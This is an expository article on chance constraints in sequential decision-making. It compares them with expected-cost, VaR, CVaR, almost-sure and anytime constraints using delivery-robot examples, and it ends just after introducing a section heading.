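# Chance constraints in sequential decision-making: keeping total cost within a budget with a given probability

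## What a chance constraint requires

A chance constraint is a condition that a decision must meet with at least a stated probability, such as 95%, rather than always or on average. Operations researchers introduced the idea in the 1950s to plan industrial production under uncertain demand. Engineers and computer scientists now apply it to agents that act step by step, such as robots, energy storage controllers, and programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward). The constraint usually limits the probability that a quantity that builds up over time, such as energy used or money spent, exceeds a fixed budget.

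### A robot with one battery

A delivery robot leaves its depot each morning with 100 units of charge, drops off parcels and has to get back. Headwinds and detours make its energy use unpredictable. The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (here the robot's position, the parcels on board and the current wind), a set of actions (which street to take, whether to turn back), and transition probabilities (the chance of each next state given the current state and action). Each action also earns a reward, such as one point per parcel delivered, and incurs a cost, here the energy it uses.

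A policy, written π, is the rule that picks the robot's actions, possibly at random, from what the robot has observed. One complete day is a trajectory: the sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs. The same policy produces different trajectories on different days. The costs along a trajectory add up to the total cost C, which is therefore a random number, and the battery sets the budget, d = 100. The violation probability q(π) is the probability that C exceeds d under π. The designer chooses a tolerance δ, the largest violation probability allowed, and looks for the policy that solves

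maximise E_π[total reward] subject to P_π(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ.

The constraint is the same as q(π) ≤ δ. With δ = 0.05, the robot may run out of charge on at most one day in twenty in the long run. In finance terms, the value-at-risk of C (the cost level exceeded with probability at most δ) must be no higher than d. Similar examples are common in the field. For example, the survey *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty.

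Many papers discount the costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, do so for tasks with no fixed end, where C is the sum of γᵗc(sₜ, aₜ) over all future steps. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite, but it changes what the budget means. At γ = 0.99, a unit of charge used at step 100 counts as only 0.37 units. This describes a battery poorly, and a finite day with γ = 1 is the natural choice there. Lu and Yi also let the policy depend on features of the trajectory so far, as well as the current state. This is useful for the robot, which should act differently with 60 units left than with 12, even at the same corner with the same parcels and the same wind.

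Raising δ keeps every policy that was already acceptable and may admit others, so the best achievable result can only stay the same or improve. Kim and Jang (2026) point this out for sequences of medical treatments and equipment overhauls in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*. How much the result changes with δ depends on the task. In one experiment in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), a robot could cut through a picking zone at the risk of contact or take a longer way round. Lowering the permitted probability of contact from 0.30 to 0.02 raised the average cost of a journey by about half, from 22.41 to 33.99. The method met these limits only on average over time, and single instances could exceed them at the intermediate settings.

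### Limits on a total, on each step and on a whole run

Suppose the robot must also keep off the tram tracks. Being on the tracks is a matter of which state the robot is in, and there are two ways to limit it. A per-step constraint applies to each moment separately: for every t, the probability that the robot is on the tracks at step t is at most δ. A joint chance constraint applies to the run as a whole:

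P_π(sₜ is safe for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

The joint probability of a violation can differ greatly from the per-step probability, and the per-step probabilities alone don't determine it. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of being on the tracks at each of 20 steps. If the steps are independent, it is on the tracks at some point in about 18% of runs. If each run has the robot on the tracks at either all 20 steps or none, the figure is 1%. If it is never on the tracks at more than one step in a run, the figure is 20%. For most purposes the joint probability matters more, because being safe at the other nineteen steps doesn't make up for being hit by a tram at one.

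The joint constraint is a special case of the constraint on total cost, in which each step in an unsafe state costs 1, every other step costs 0, and the budget is 0. Without discounting, C is the number of unsafe steps, so P(C ≤ 0) is the probability that the whole run stays safe, and the two constraints admit the same policies. This equivalence also holds with discounting, because a positive cost stays positive when multiplied by γᵗ. Any method that can handle a chance constraint on total cost can therefore also handle the requirement to stay in a safe set.

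The distribution of cost at each stage is not enough to determine the probability that the total exceeds the budget. Kim and Jang prove this with two strategies over two stages, where each stage costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under the first strategy, a single coin toss determines the cost of both stages, so the total is 0 or 2. Under the second, each stage has its own toss, so the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average total is 1 in both cases, but with a budget of 1, the first strategy exceeds the budget half the time and the second a quarter of the time. With h stages and a budget of h − 1, these probabilities become 1/2 and 2⁻ʰ.

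A chance constraint can be written as an expectation, since any probability is the average of a score that is either 0 or 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) writes the joint constraint this way, scoring a run 1 if it stays safe throughout and 0 otherwise, and requiring an average score of at least 1 − δ. However, the score depends on the whole trajectory and does not split into a sum of per-step terms, which standard methods for MDPs need.

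One can replace the score with a quantity that does split across steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the usual method, which uses Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here that sum equals the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number below δ therefore guarantees the joint constraint, but it also rules out some policies that satisfy it. For example, a robot that gets stuck on the tracks for ten steps in 2% of its runs has a joint violation probability of 0.02 and an expected count of 0.2. If δ is 0.05, the robot satisfies the joint constraint, but its expected count is four times the limit.

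Operations researchers also call a constraint "joint" when it covers several requirements at once, whether or not they fall at different times. Lu and Yi allow several budgets, each with its own tolerance. If the robot has a 5% tolerance for running out of charge and another 5% for running out of time, the probability that it runs out of at least one may be as high as 10%. A joint constraint would set a single tolerance for that combined probability.

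### Randomness in the run, doubt about the model, errors in the test

Papers on this subject attach the phrase "with probability 95%" to quite different things, often with the same Greek letter.

The tolerance δ concerns randomness within a run. Even a designer who knew every transition probability exactly would see C vary, because the wind differs from day to day. In *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019) call this internal uncertainty and contrast it with parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the costs and transition probabilities. For example, the designer may have to estimate how often the wind turns from only thirty days of records, and any error in that estimate would be present every day.

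Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, put a probability on doubt of this second sort. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, give the criterion in a Bayesian form. The data yield a posterior distribution f over possible transition models P. One then seeks a policy π and the highest number y for which

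P_{P∼f}(ρ(π, P) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ρ(π, P) is the expected return of π if P is the true model. The probability ranges over models, and the averaging over runs has already taken place inside ρ.

A high-confidence guarantee about average cost can hold even when the robot often runs out of charge. Suppose the designer knows the model perfectly, and the robot needs 60 units of charge on 80% of days and 130 on the rest, an average of 74. The designer can then be certain, not just 95% confident, that average use is below 80. But the robot still runs out of charge one day in five, four times as often as a chance constraint on the cost of a run would permit with a 5% tolerance.

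In some problems, the chance constraint should apply to the expected cost. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz consider costs summed over many instances, such as the inventory costs of many supply items, where random variation largely cancels out but errors in the parameters do not. They study how to stock relief goods in a slow disaster such as a famine, and look for the ordering policy with the smallest budget that covers the expected total cost with a given probability over the unknown parameters. Variation does not cancel out this way for a robot with one battery, because charge left over from one day cannot make up for a shortage on another.

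Kim and Jang warn that the name "chance-constrained Markov decision process" covers both problems. *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser, 2025) is a recent example of the kind with random parameters. It treats costs, and in one version also transition probabilities, as random variables. Its joint chance constraint requires that, with a given probability, several expected discounted costs all stay within their limits.

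The mathematics differs too. When only the costs are in doubt, a policy's expected discounted cost is the sum of ρ(s, a)c(s, a) over all states and actions, where ρ(s, a) now stands for the discounted share of time the policy spends taking action a in state s. This sum is linear in ρ. If the unknown costs are jointly Gaussian, with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the sum is Gaussian as well, and keeping it below a limit ξ with probability p means

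ρᵀμ + Φ⁻¹(p)·√(ρᵀΣρ) ≤ ξ.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the standard normal quantile, 1.645 for p = 0.95. For p of at least one half, this constraint is convex and standard solvers can handle it. Delage and Mannor showed that such Gaussian cases can be solved efficiently but found other forms of uncertainty intractable. Varagapriya and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption. If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's one-sided inequality replaces the normal quantile with √(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.36 at p = 0.95, a much wider margin for the same nominal guarantee. Their joint problem is nonconvex in general, so they use convex approximations to bound its optimal value above and below. None of this transfers directly to the robot's battery, because the linearity came from averaging over runs.

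More data reduces uncertainty about the model, but Kim and Jang stress that C still varies from one run to the next, even for someone who knows the dynamics exactly.

A third probability, the certification error ζ, belongs to a statistical test. Because q(π) can't be observed directly, the test estimates it from a finite sample, which may be misleading, and then accepts or rejects the policy. Lu and Yi distinguish ζ from the allowed violation probability δ. With probability at least 1 − ζ, their algorithm returns a policy whose violation probability is at most δ. If δ = 0.05, ζ = 0.01 and a hundred teams run the procedure on independent data, on average at most one team gets a policy that breaks the 5% limit, possibly by a lot. The other teams' robots may still run out of charge on up to 5% of days, and a smaller ζ would not reduce that limit.

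Errors of this type can also add up during training. For a learner that starts from a safe policy, Mestres and colleagues give a guarantee that covers the first K updates together and holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the error allowed at each update. A 99% guarantee over a thousand updates therefore requires a δ̄ of 0.00001. The same paper uses δ, without the bar, for the collision tolerance. Behzadian and colleagues use δ in a second version of the percentile criterion, where the probability is over datasets drawn from one true model. Their δ is therefore a certification error attached to an average return. Because the notation differs between papers, one has to check what varies inside the probability to tell a tolerance from a certification error.

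### From heating oil to policies

Chance constraints began with the problem of scheduling heating oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) addressed in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) later described how the work came about. The first model treated nature as an opponent in a game, so its plans guarded against a "clairvoyant malevolence" that seemed wrong for weather. The company's policy was to supply all demand, but on several occasions it had been unable to. The modellers therefore wanted a rule that would hold almost all the time and explicitly allowed for occasional failure.

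Charnes and Cooper (1959) gave the idea its general form in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. The problem was sequential from the start, because they sought decision rules for planning over time. In the 1972 account, the decision for period k may depend on anything the planner observed in periods 1 to k − 1, so the decision rule is what is now called a policy. Charnes and colleagues also distinguish total from conditional probability. A robot whose battery runs out on 5% of all days meets a total limit of 5%, even if nearly all the failures fall on days that began with a storm. A conditional limit would also require a failure rate of at most 5% on those stormy days.

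Much of the later theory concerns when the permitted plans form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two permitted plans is also permitted. If they do and the objective is suitable, a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, studied limits on a joint probability. When only the right-hand sides of linear constraints are random (the demands, say), they found that the joint probability often fails to be concave in the plan, but that its logarithm is concave for an important class of problems, which is enough to make the permitted set convex. This result did not carry over to random coefficients. András Prékopa (1971), in *Logarithmic Concave Measures with Application to Stochastic Programming*, obtained the same concavity of the logarithm for a wide family of distributions, those whose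 density has a concave logarithm, including the normal distribution. This family is an exception, and Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) note that the permitted set can be nonconvex even when the constraint is linear in the plan and in the random quantities.

Prékopa's result also requires a source of randomness that the plan cannot influence. Oil production, for example, does not change the weather. A policy, by contrast, helps determine the distribution of its own trajectories, because the robot's route determines which winds and crossings it meets. Lu and Yi observe that the permitted set for MDPs is generally nonconvex. Suppose a journey has two legs, each with a choice between a fast hilly street that costs 1 unit and a slow flat one that costs nothing, and the budget is 1. One policy takes the hilly street first and then the flat one, and another does the reverse. Both always cost exactly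 1 unit, so neither exceeds the budget. If the robot mixes them by tossing a fair coin on each leg, the average cost is still 1, but it takes both hills in a quarter of its runs, so q rises from 0 to 1/4. If it instead tosses the coin once at the start and follows the chosen policy throughout, q returns to 0. The robot must then remember on the second leg what it did on the first, because its position on the map does not contain that information.

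## How it differs from limits on the average, the tail and the worst case

Most constrained reinforcement learning limits the average of the total cost C, not the probability that C exceeds the budget d. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reviews the standard algorithms, such as constrained policy optimisation (CPO), and notes that all of them constrain an expectation. Other researchers limit the average of the worst outcomes, or require every run to stay within the budget. A policy can satisfy one of these limits and violate another with the same d.

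### Average, quantile and tail

An expected-cost constraint requires

E_π[C] ≤ d.

A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP in which the agent maximises reward while keeping expected cost within a limit. Limits on expected cost are popular because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so expected cost splits across steps just as expected reward does. Lu and Yi note that a designer who knows the transition probabilities can then find the best policy by linear programming. Learning is also easier, because the designer can deduct λ, the Lagrange multiplier, from the reward r for each unit of cost c and run an ordinary learning algorithm on the combined reward r − λc. Wachi and colleagues point out that, if reward and cost have the same discount factor, a policy's value under this combined reward is its value under r minus λ times its expected cost.

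Value-at-risk is a quantile of the cost:

VaR_δ(C) = min{z : P(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − δ}.

The constraint VaR_δ(C) ≤ d is equivalent to the chance constraint P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ, because VaR_δ(C) is the smallest z for which P(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − δ. If the chance constraint holds, d is one such z, so VaR_δ(C) is at most d. Conversely, if VaR_δ(C) ≤ d, then P(C ≤ d) ≥ P(C ≤ VaR_δ(C)) ≥ 1 − δ. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, checked this on a portfolio of ten clusters of loans with 1,000 scenarios for their returns. Maximising the return under either form of the constraint gave the same ten weights.

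Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst δ share of outcomes. It equals the average of VaR_u(C) over all u between 0 and δ. Since VaR_u(C) can only rise as u shrinks, every term in that average is at least VaR_δ(C), and so

CVaR_δ(C) ≥ VaR_δ(C).

A policy with CVaR_δ(C) ≤ d therefore satisfies the chance constraint. It also satisfies the expected-cost constraint, because the average cost of the worst outcomes is never below the average cost of all outcomes.

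In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stan Uryasev showed how to calculate VaR and optimise CVaR at the same time. Their formula is

CVaR_δ(C) = min over η of { η + (1/δ)·E[max(0, C − η)] }.

Here η is a trial threshold. Raising it increases the first term at rate 1 and decreases the second at rate P(C > η)/δ. The expression therefore falls while P(C > η) is above δ and rises once it is below δ. Its minimum is at the value-at-risk, where it equals the average over the worst δ share of outcomes. If several values of η give the same minimum, the value-at-risk is the lowest of them.

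Papers label these quantities differently. Sarykalin and colleagues index them by the confidence level 1 − δ, so their subscript of 0.95 corresponds to 0.05 in the formulas above. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) uses α for the confidence level in its CVaR problem and for the budget in its chance-constrained problem.

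### Four policies under one budget

Suppose the budget is 10 and the tolerance is 0.05, and the designer has four policies to choose from.

| Policy | Cost of a run | Average | Violation probability | CVaR | Average ≤ 10 | Chance constraint | CVaR ≤ 10 | Never above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (90%) or 50 (10%) | 5 | 10% | 50 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| B | 9 (96%) or 1,000 (4%) | 48.64 | 4% | 801.8 | fail | pass | fail | fail |
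| C | 8 (95%) or 12 (5%) | 8.2 | 5% | 12 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| D | 8 (97%) or 11 (3%) | 8.09 | 3% | 9.8 | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The CVaR of B and D has to include some lower-cost runs, because their costly outcomes make up less than 5% of runs. The worst 5% of B's runs consists of the 4% that cost 1,000 and another 1% that cost 9, so its CVaR is (0.04 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 9)/0.05 = 801.8. Averaging only the costs above VaR would give 1,000 for B and 11 for D, and D would wrongly fail the test. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) derives the properties of CVaR for discrete costs like these, where the boundary of the tail can fall within a group of runs that have the same cost.

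The minimisation formula gives the same answers. For D, the trial threshold η = 8 gives 8 + 0.03 × 3/0.05 = 9.8, while η = 10 gives 10.6. For C, every η from 8 to 12 gives 12, and the smallest such η, 8, is C's value-at-risk.

Policy A costs five times the budget on one run in ten, twice as often as the tolerance allows, but its other runs cost nothing, so its average is only 5. A policy can even meet the limit on the average while exceeding the budget on 95% of runs, if it costs 10.5 on those runs and nothing on the rest, for an average of 9.975. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) observes that a limit on the average amount of violation can allow some violation in every run. For instance, a robot that spends one step on the tram tracks every day meets a limit of one expected unsafe step per day.

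Policy B shows the opposite problem, since it satisfies the chance constraint by a margin even though its average cost is almost five times the budget. It would still satisfy the constraint if the cost of 1,000 were a million, because the constraint depends only on how often C exceeds 10. A tiny change in the tolerance δ can also change whether a policy satisfies the constraint. B's value-at-risk is 9 at δ = 0.04 but 1,000 at δ = 0.039. CVaR changes continuously with δ and is already 1,000 at δ = 0.04.

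CVaR does not cap the size of a violation either, so it allows a large overrun if the overrun is rare enough. A policy that costs 8 on 99.9% of runs and 100 on the rest has a CVaR of 9.84, which meets the budget of 10 even though the worst run costs ten times that much.

### Which limit suits which purpose

Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, calls expectation constraints "generally ridiculous" for matters such as the safety of a structure or the avoidance of bankruptcy. He accepts them for long-run operation, where ups and downs can average out. Policy A suits that setting. Suppose a company runs it 1,000 times, with independent costs, and pays the total at the end from a pooled budget of 10,000. The expected total is 5,000 with a standard deviation of about 474, so an overrun is almost impossible. Under policy B, the expected total would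 be 48,640. If the company only cares about the pooled total, a chance constraint on each run is the wrong test, because it rejects A and accepts B.

A chance constraint fits best when a run either succeeds or fails and the size of the overrun matters little. For example, a robot whose battery holds 100 units of charge will stop in the street whether its trip needs 101 units or 130. Chow and colleagues recommend chance constraints when failure is a well-defined state, such as a collision. They also do not discount costs in their chance-constrained problem, reasoning that a later threat to safety is often as important as a present one.

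CVaR can be a poor replacement in such cases. Take the joint constraint on staying off the tram tracks, where each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 0. CVaR is at least as high as the average, and a cost that is never negative averages zero only if it is always zero. So CVaR_δ(C) ≤ 0 requires that the robot never touch the tracks, whatever δ the designer picked. The designer can allow some risk again by scoring each run as 0 or 1 and raising the limit to some b below 1. If a run touches the tracks with probability q, the CVaR of that score is q/δ (or 1, if q exceeds δ). The condition is then q ≤ bδ, which is a chance constraint with a smaller tolerance.

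The argument for CVaR is that it reflects how severe the bad outcomes are. Rockafellar objects to chance constraints because the confidence level alone does not settle what happens in the remaining cases: "is there merely inconvenience or a disaster?" When the cost measures real damage, the difference between 12 and 1,000 matters. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the CVaR of the episode cost. The robot incurs cost when it comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, and the episode ends if it comes within a shorter collision distance. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) sets a separate CVaR limit for each of several costs.

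Optimisation makes the problem worse, because it can lower the quantile by moving losses further into the tail. Sarykalin and colleagues compared two portfolios of ten bonds over 1,000 scenarios, one chosen to minimise the 99% value-at-risk (VaR) and the other the 99% CVaR, both measured relative to the mean. The first had a lower VaR (0.0005 against 0.0023), but its average loss in the worst 1% of scenarios was 13% higher and its largest loss was 12% higher. They also cite a study of a credit portfolio, with 20,000 scenarios, in which minimising VaR raised the average loss in the worst 1% of scenarios by about 16%. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes a related effect in control engineering, in which controllers under a chance constraint make some runs unsafe to reduce cost.

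CVaR is also a coherent risk measure, a notion from banking regulation that Rockafellar generalises. Such a measure gives a fixed cost its own value, never gives a cost a higher value than another that is always at least as large, and, in the basic version, scales with the units. It also behaves sensibly when a sequence of costs converges to a limit, and its value for two costs combined is never more than the sum of their separate values. VaR breaks the last rule. Suppose a company has two robots, each of which independently causes a loss of 100 on 4% of days. At δ = 0.05, each robot has a VaR of 0, but together they cause a loss on 7.84% of days, so their joint VaR is 100. The CVaR is 80 for each robot and 103.2 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

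For a financial portfolio, coherence makes the optimisation much easier. If the loss is a convex function of the holdings in every scenario, its CVaR is also convex, and with linear losses and finitely many scenarios the problem becomes a linear program. This advantage does not carry over directly to policies, because choosing between two policies at random is different from holding half of each of two assets. Suppose one policy always costs 10 and another costs 0 on 97.5% of runs and 20 on the rest. Both have a CVaR of 10 at δ = 0.05. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start of each run to choose between them has a CVaR of 12.5, because its worst 5% contains runs at 20 from one policy and runs at 10 from the other. If both policies meet a limit on the average or on the violation probability, the coin toss can't break it, since the agent's figure is the mean of the two policies' figures.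 The minimisation formula does carry over to policies. Once η is fixed, it contains an ordinary expectation of a quantity that grows smoothly with the overrun, whereas the score in a chance constraint jumps from 0 to 1 at the budget.

CVaR is also harder to trust when data are scarce, because it depends on the tail. If the designer of policy B has underestimated the cost of a breakdown, and it is really 5,000, the CVaR is about 4,002 instead of 801.8, but the violation probability is still 4%. Sarykalin and colleagues recommend CVaR when there is a good model of the tail, and think VaR may do better otherwise. They report a simulation study in which CVaR estimates were generally less stable than VaR estimates, especially for heavy-tailed distributions. But they consider that comparison flawed, because it used the same confidence level for both and so measured different parts of the distribution.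 In one credit risk example, the CVaR at 95% equalled the VaR at 99%.

The choice between a limit on value-at-risk (VaR) and one on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) may depend on who has to cover large losses. A trader may prefer a VaR limit because the firm bears the losses beyond it, while the firm's owner has to cover those losses and so has reason to prefer a CVaR limit.

A designer who wants to state limits as probabilities but also control severity can set several chance constraints on the same cost. Rockafellar describes such a series of thresholds, though he prefers to build it from coherent measures. For example, the cost may exceed 10 on at most 5% of runs and 100 on at most 0.1%. Policy B fails the second condition, while policies C and D meet both. These constraints are easier to explain to an operator than a CVaR limit, and they don't require an estimate of how bad the worst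 runs are. However, as with a single chance constraint, they don't limit how far the cost can exceed the highest threshold.

### When no run may exceed the budget

An almost-sure constraint requires

P_π(C ≤ d) = 1.

The almost-sure constraint is a chance constraint with δ = 0, and it implies all the other limits discussed so far. CVaR links it to the expected-cost constraint, because CVaR approaches the highest possible cost as δ approaches 0 and the average cost as δ approaches 1. None of the four policies above satisfies the almost-sure constraint, though a policy that always costs exactly 10 would.

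A limit on the worst case is the natural choice when a single failure is intolerable and the agent can prevent it. Chen and colleagues describe keeping every trajectory safe as ideal but ambitious, and settle for safety with high probability. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure formulations usually achieve a higher level of safety but lower reward. Whether any policy can satisfy an almost-sure constraint depends on the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) considers agents that may suffer one unit of damage at each step and must keep the total below a fixed number. Each MDP has a minimum budget for which this is possible, and learning that minimum is essentially the same as learning which policies are acceptable.

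Unbounded noise often makes the worst-case cost infinite. Suppose the cost of a run is normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and the budget is 10. The violation probability is about one in 3.5 million, and at δ = 0.05 the value-at-risk is 6.64 and the CVaR is 7.06, so the policy passes every other test easily. It fails the almost-sure test, however, because a normally distributed cost can exceed any finite budget. If every available policy has noise of this kind, the optimisation has no feasible solution. Rockafellar similarly notes that there may be no building design that guarantees compliance under storms, floods or earthquakes.

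An agent spending money can be certain of staying within its budget if it can stop buying, stopping costs nothing, and each purchase has a known maximum price. A flying robot in a headwind can't guarantee this by stopping, because staying in the air also uses charge.

A designer might cut the normal distribution off at some level, on the grounds that it is only a model and real winds have a maximum strength, and may then find a policy that satisfies the almost-sure constraint. But the guarantee then holds only if the wind never exceeds the cut-off. The probability that it does is left in the assumptions, whereas a chance constraint makes it explicit.

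Training can weaken the guarantee too. *Saute RL* (2022) gives any violation of the almost-sure constraint an infinite cost, then approximates that cost with a large finite penalty. The resulting policy is close to the almost-sure solution in many practical cases, but not all.

Allowing a positive tolerance does not always make the problem solvable either. Suppose every step carries at least a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the safe set, whatever the agent does. A run of 1,000 steps can stay safe with a probability of about 99.9%, but an endless run will eventually leave the safe set with probability one, so no tolerance below 1 is achievable. For such systems, the designer has to fix the length of the run before a joint chance constraint can be met.

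### Limits that hold at every moment

All the limits so far apply to the cost at the end of the run. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter requirement, the anytime constraint:

P_π(c₁ + … + c_k ≤ d for every k up to the last step) = 1.

If costs are never negative, the running total is highest at the end, and this is just the almost-sure constraint. The two differ when the agent can recover some of what it has spent. McMahan and Zhu give the example of a car whose tank capacity is the budget and whose refuelling stops count as negative costs. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the first stretch of road needs 12 and the next station supplies 5. The total is 7, within the budget, but the car ran dry before it reached the station. An anytime constraint rules this plan out. (The model needs some care in the other direction, because a plain running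 total would also credit the car with fuel that doesn't fit in the tank.)

McMahan and Zhu prove that policies that are optimal under an expected-cost or chance constraint can violate an anytime constraint by any amount. Lowering the budget until the violations stop can produce a policy that is arbitrarily far from the best one. Unbounded noise is also a problem for the anytime constraint. Their exact method lets the agent take an action only if every possible cost of that action keeps the running total within the budget, and assumes each action has finitely many possible costs. Their approximate method covers other distributions but still needs an upper limit on the cost of a step.

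Requiring the budget to hold with certainty also makes the best achievable reward very sensitive to the budget. Suppose one route costs exactly 10 and earns 100, another costs 3 and earns 1, and the budget drops from 10 to 9.99. Under an expected-cost constraint, the agent can take the first route on 99.86% of runs and the second on the rest, so the average reward falls only from 100 to 99.86. Under a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, it can take the first route on only 5% of runs, and the average reward falls to 5.95. Under an anytime constraint, it can never take the first route, and earns 1. Randomising doesn't help under an anytime constraint, because every action the agent might draw has to be safe. McMahan and Zhu show that for any random policy that meets an anytime constraint, there is a deterministic one that meets it and earns at least as much.

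## Tracking the remaining budget: exact solution by dynamic programming

If designers know every transition probability and the run has a fixed length, they can solve a chance-constrained problem exactly. The method adds the remaining budget, b, to the state. With this larger state, the probability of exceeding the budget is an expected cost, so the standard methods for a constrained MDP apply.

### Why the current state is not enough

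Suppose a delivery robot has to drive down three streets. On each one it can go fast, which earns 2 and causes an incident with probability 0.2, or slow, which earns 1 and is safe. Incidents on different streets are independent. The operator allows at most one incident per run, so each incident costs 1 and the budget is d = 1. The tolerance is δ = 0.05.

A robot that always goes fast earns 6, but it has two or more incidents with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. If it goes slow only on the last street, it earns 5 and exceeds the budget only when it has incidents on both fast streets, which has probability 0.04. Going fast on the last street with probability 0.156 uses up the remaining tolerance and raises the average reward to 5.16. No policy that depends only on the street number earns a higher average reward within the tolerance.

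None of these policies depends on what has happened so far. In 64% of runs the first two streets pass without incident, and the robot can then take the third fast without risk of exceeding the budget, because one incident is allowed. It only needs to slow down if it has had exactly one incident. A robot that follows this rule earns 4 + 0.64 × 2 + 0.32 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 = 5.68, and its violation probability is still 0.04. The last term covers the runs that have already exceeded the budget, where going slow no longer helps.

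| Policy | Uses the incident count | Average reward | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | no | 6 | 0.104 |
| Fast, fast, slow | no | 5 | 0.04 |
| Fast, fast, then fast with probability 0.156 | no | 5.16 | 0.05 |
| Fast until the first incident, then slow | yes | 5.44 | 0 |
| Fast, fast, then slow only after exactly one incident | yes | 5.68 | 0.04 |
| The same, but after one incident fast with probability 0.156 | yes | 5.73 | 0.05 |

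Here, counting incidents increases the robot's earnings more than using the full 5% tolerance does. A robot that counts its incidents earns 5.44 without ever exceeding the budget, while one that doesn't count earns at most 5.16 even if it exceeds the budget in 5% of runs.

Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve an MDP, works backwards. It finds the best action in each state at the last step, uses the resulting state values to find the best action one step earlier, and so on. This works only if the prospects from a state don't depend on how the agent got there. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) explain in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that a joint chance constraint breaks this requirement because whether a run counts as safe depends on every state it has visited. Value-at-risk causes the same difficulty because it doesn't add up across steps, as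 Xia and Pan (2025) note in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*.

### A recursion for the violation probability

The remedy is to let b start at d and subtract each cost as it occurs. For a given policy π, let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the run ends over budget if the agent is in state s at step h with b left. When the run is over, at step H, nothing remains uncertain:

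q(s, b, H) = 1 if b < 0, and 0 otherwise.

At earlier steps, q is the average of its possible values one step later:

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − c, h + 1), with a = π(s, b, h).

The sum runs over the next states s′, and c is the cost of the step. In the street example the cost is random, so the sum runs over "incident" and "no incident". If the policy is random, we also average over its actions. The policy's overall violation probability is the entry for the starting state, the full budget and the first step.

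For the robot that always goes fast, q before the third street is 0 with b = 1 (it can't have two incidents on one street), 0.2 with b = 0, and 1 if the budget is already exceeded. Before the second street, q is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 with b = 1, and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 with b = 0. At the start, q is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.104, as before.

Lu and Yi prove by backward induction that the violation probability depends on the history only through s, b and h, provided the policy uses only these three. After the last step, the sign of b determines whether the budget was exceeded. At any earlier step, the current state, budget and time determine the action, and the action determines the distribution of the next state and budget. So if the claim holds at the next step, it also holds at the current one.

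Lu and Yi also treat a budget that has gone negative as permanently exhausted. This makes no difference if costs are never negative. If costs can be negative, so that the agent can recover some of what it has spent, q becomes the probability of breaking the anytime constraint rather than the constraint on the final total.

For the joint constraint on staying in a safe set, each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 0, so we only need to track whether the run has been safe so far. Schmid and colleagues do this by adding a binary variable to the state. It starts at 1 if the initial state is safe and drops to 0 permanently when the agent leaves the safe set. If the agent can never leave an unsafe state, such as a crash, the variable is unnecessary because the current state already shows whether the run has been safe.

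Choosing the action that minimises q at each step, instead of following a given policy, yields the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve. If that probability is above δ, the problem has no solution. Xia and Pan use a minimisation of this kind to maximise a quantile of the total reward. For each target reward λ (not a Lagrange multiplier here), they find the policy least likely to fall below it, and then search over λ. The equivalent for costs is to find the smallest budget that some policy can keep with probability 95%.

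### The constraint becomes linear

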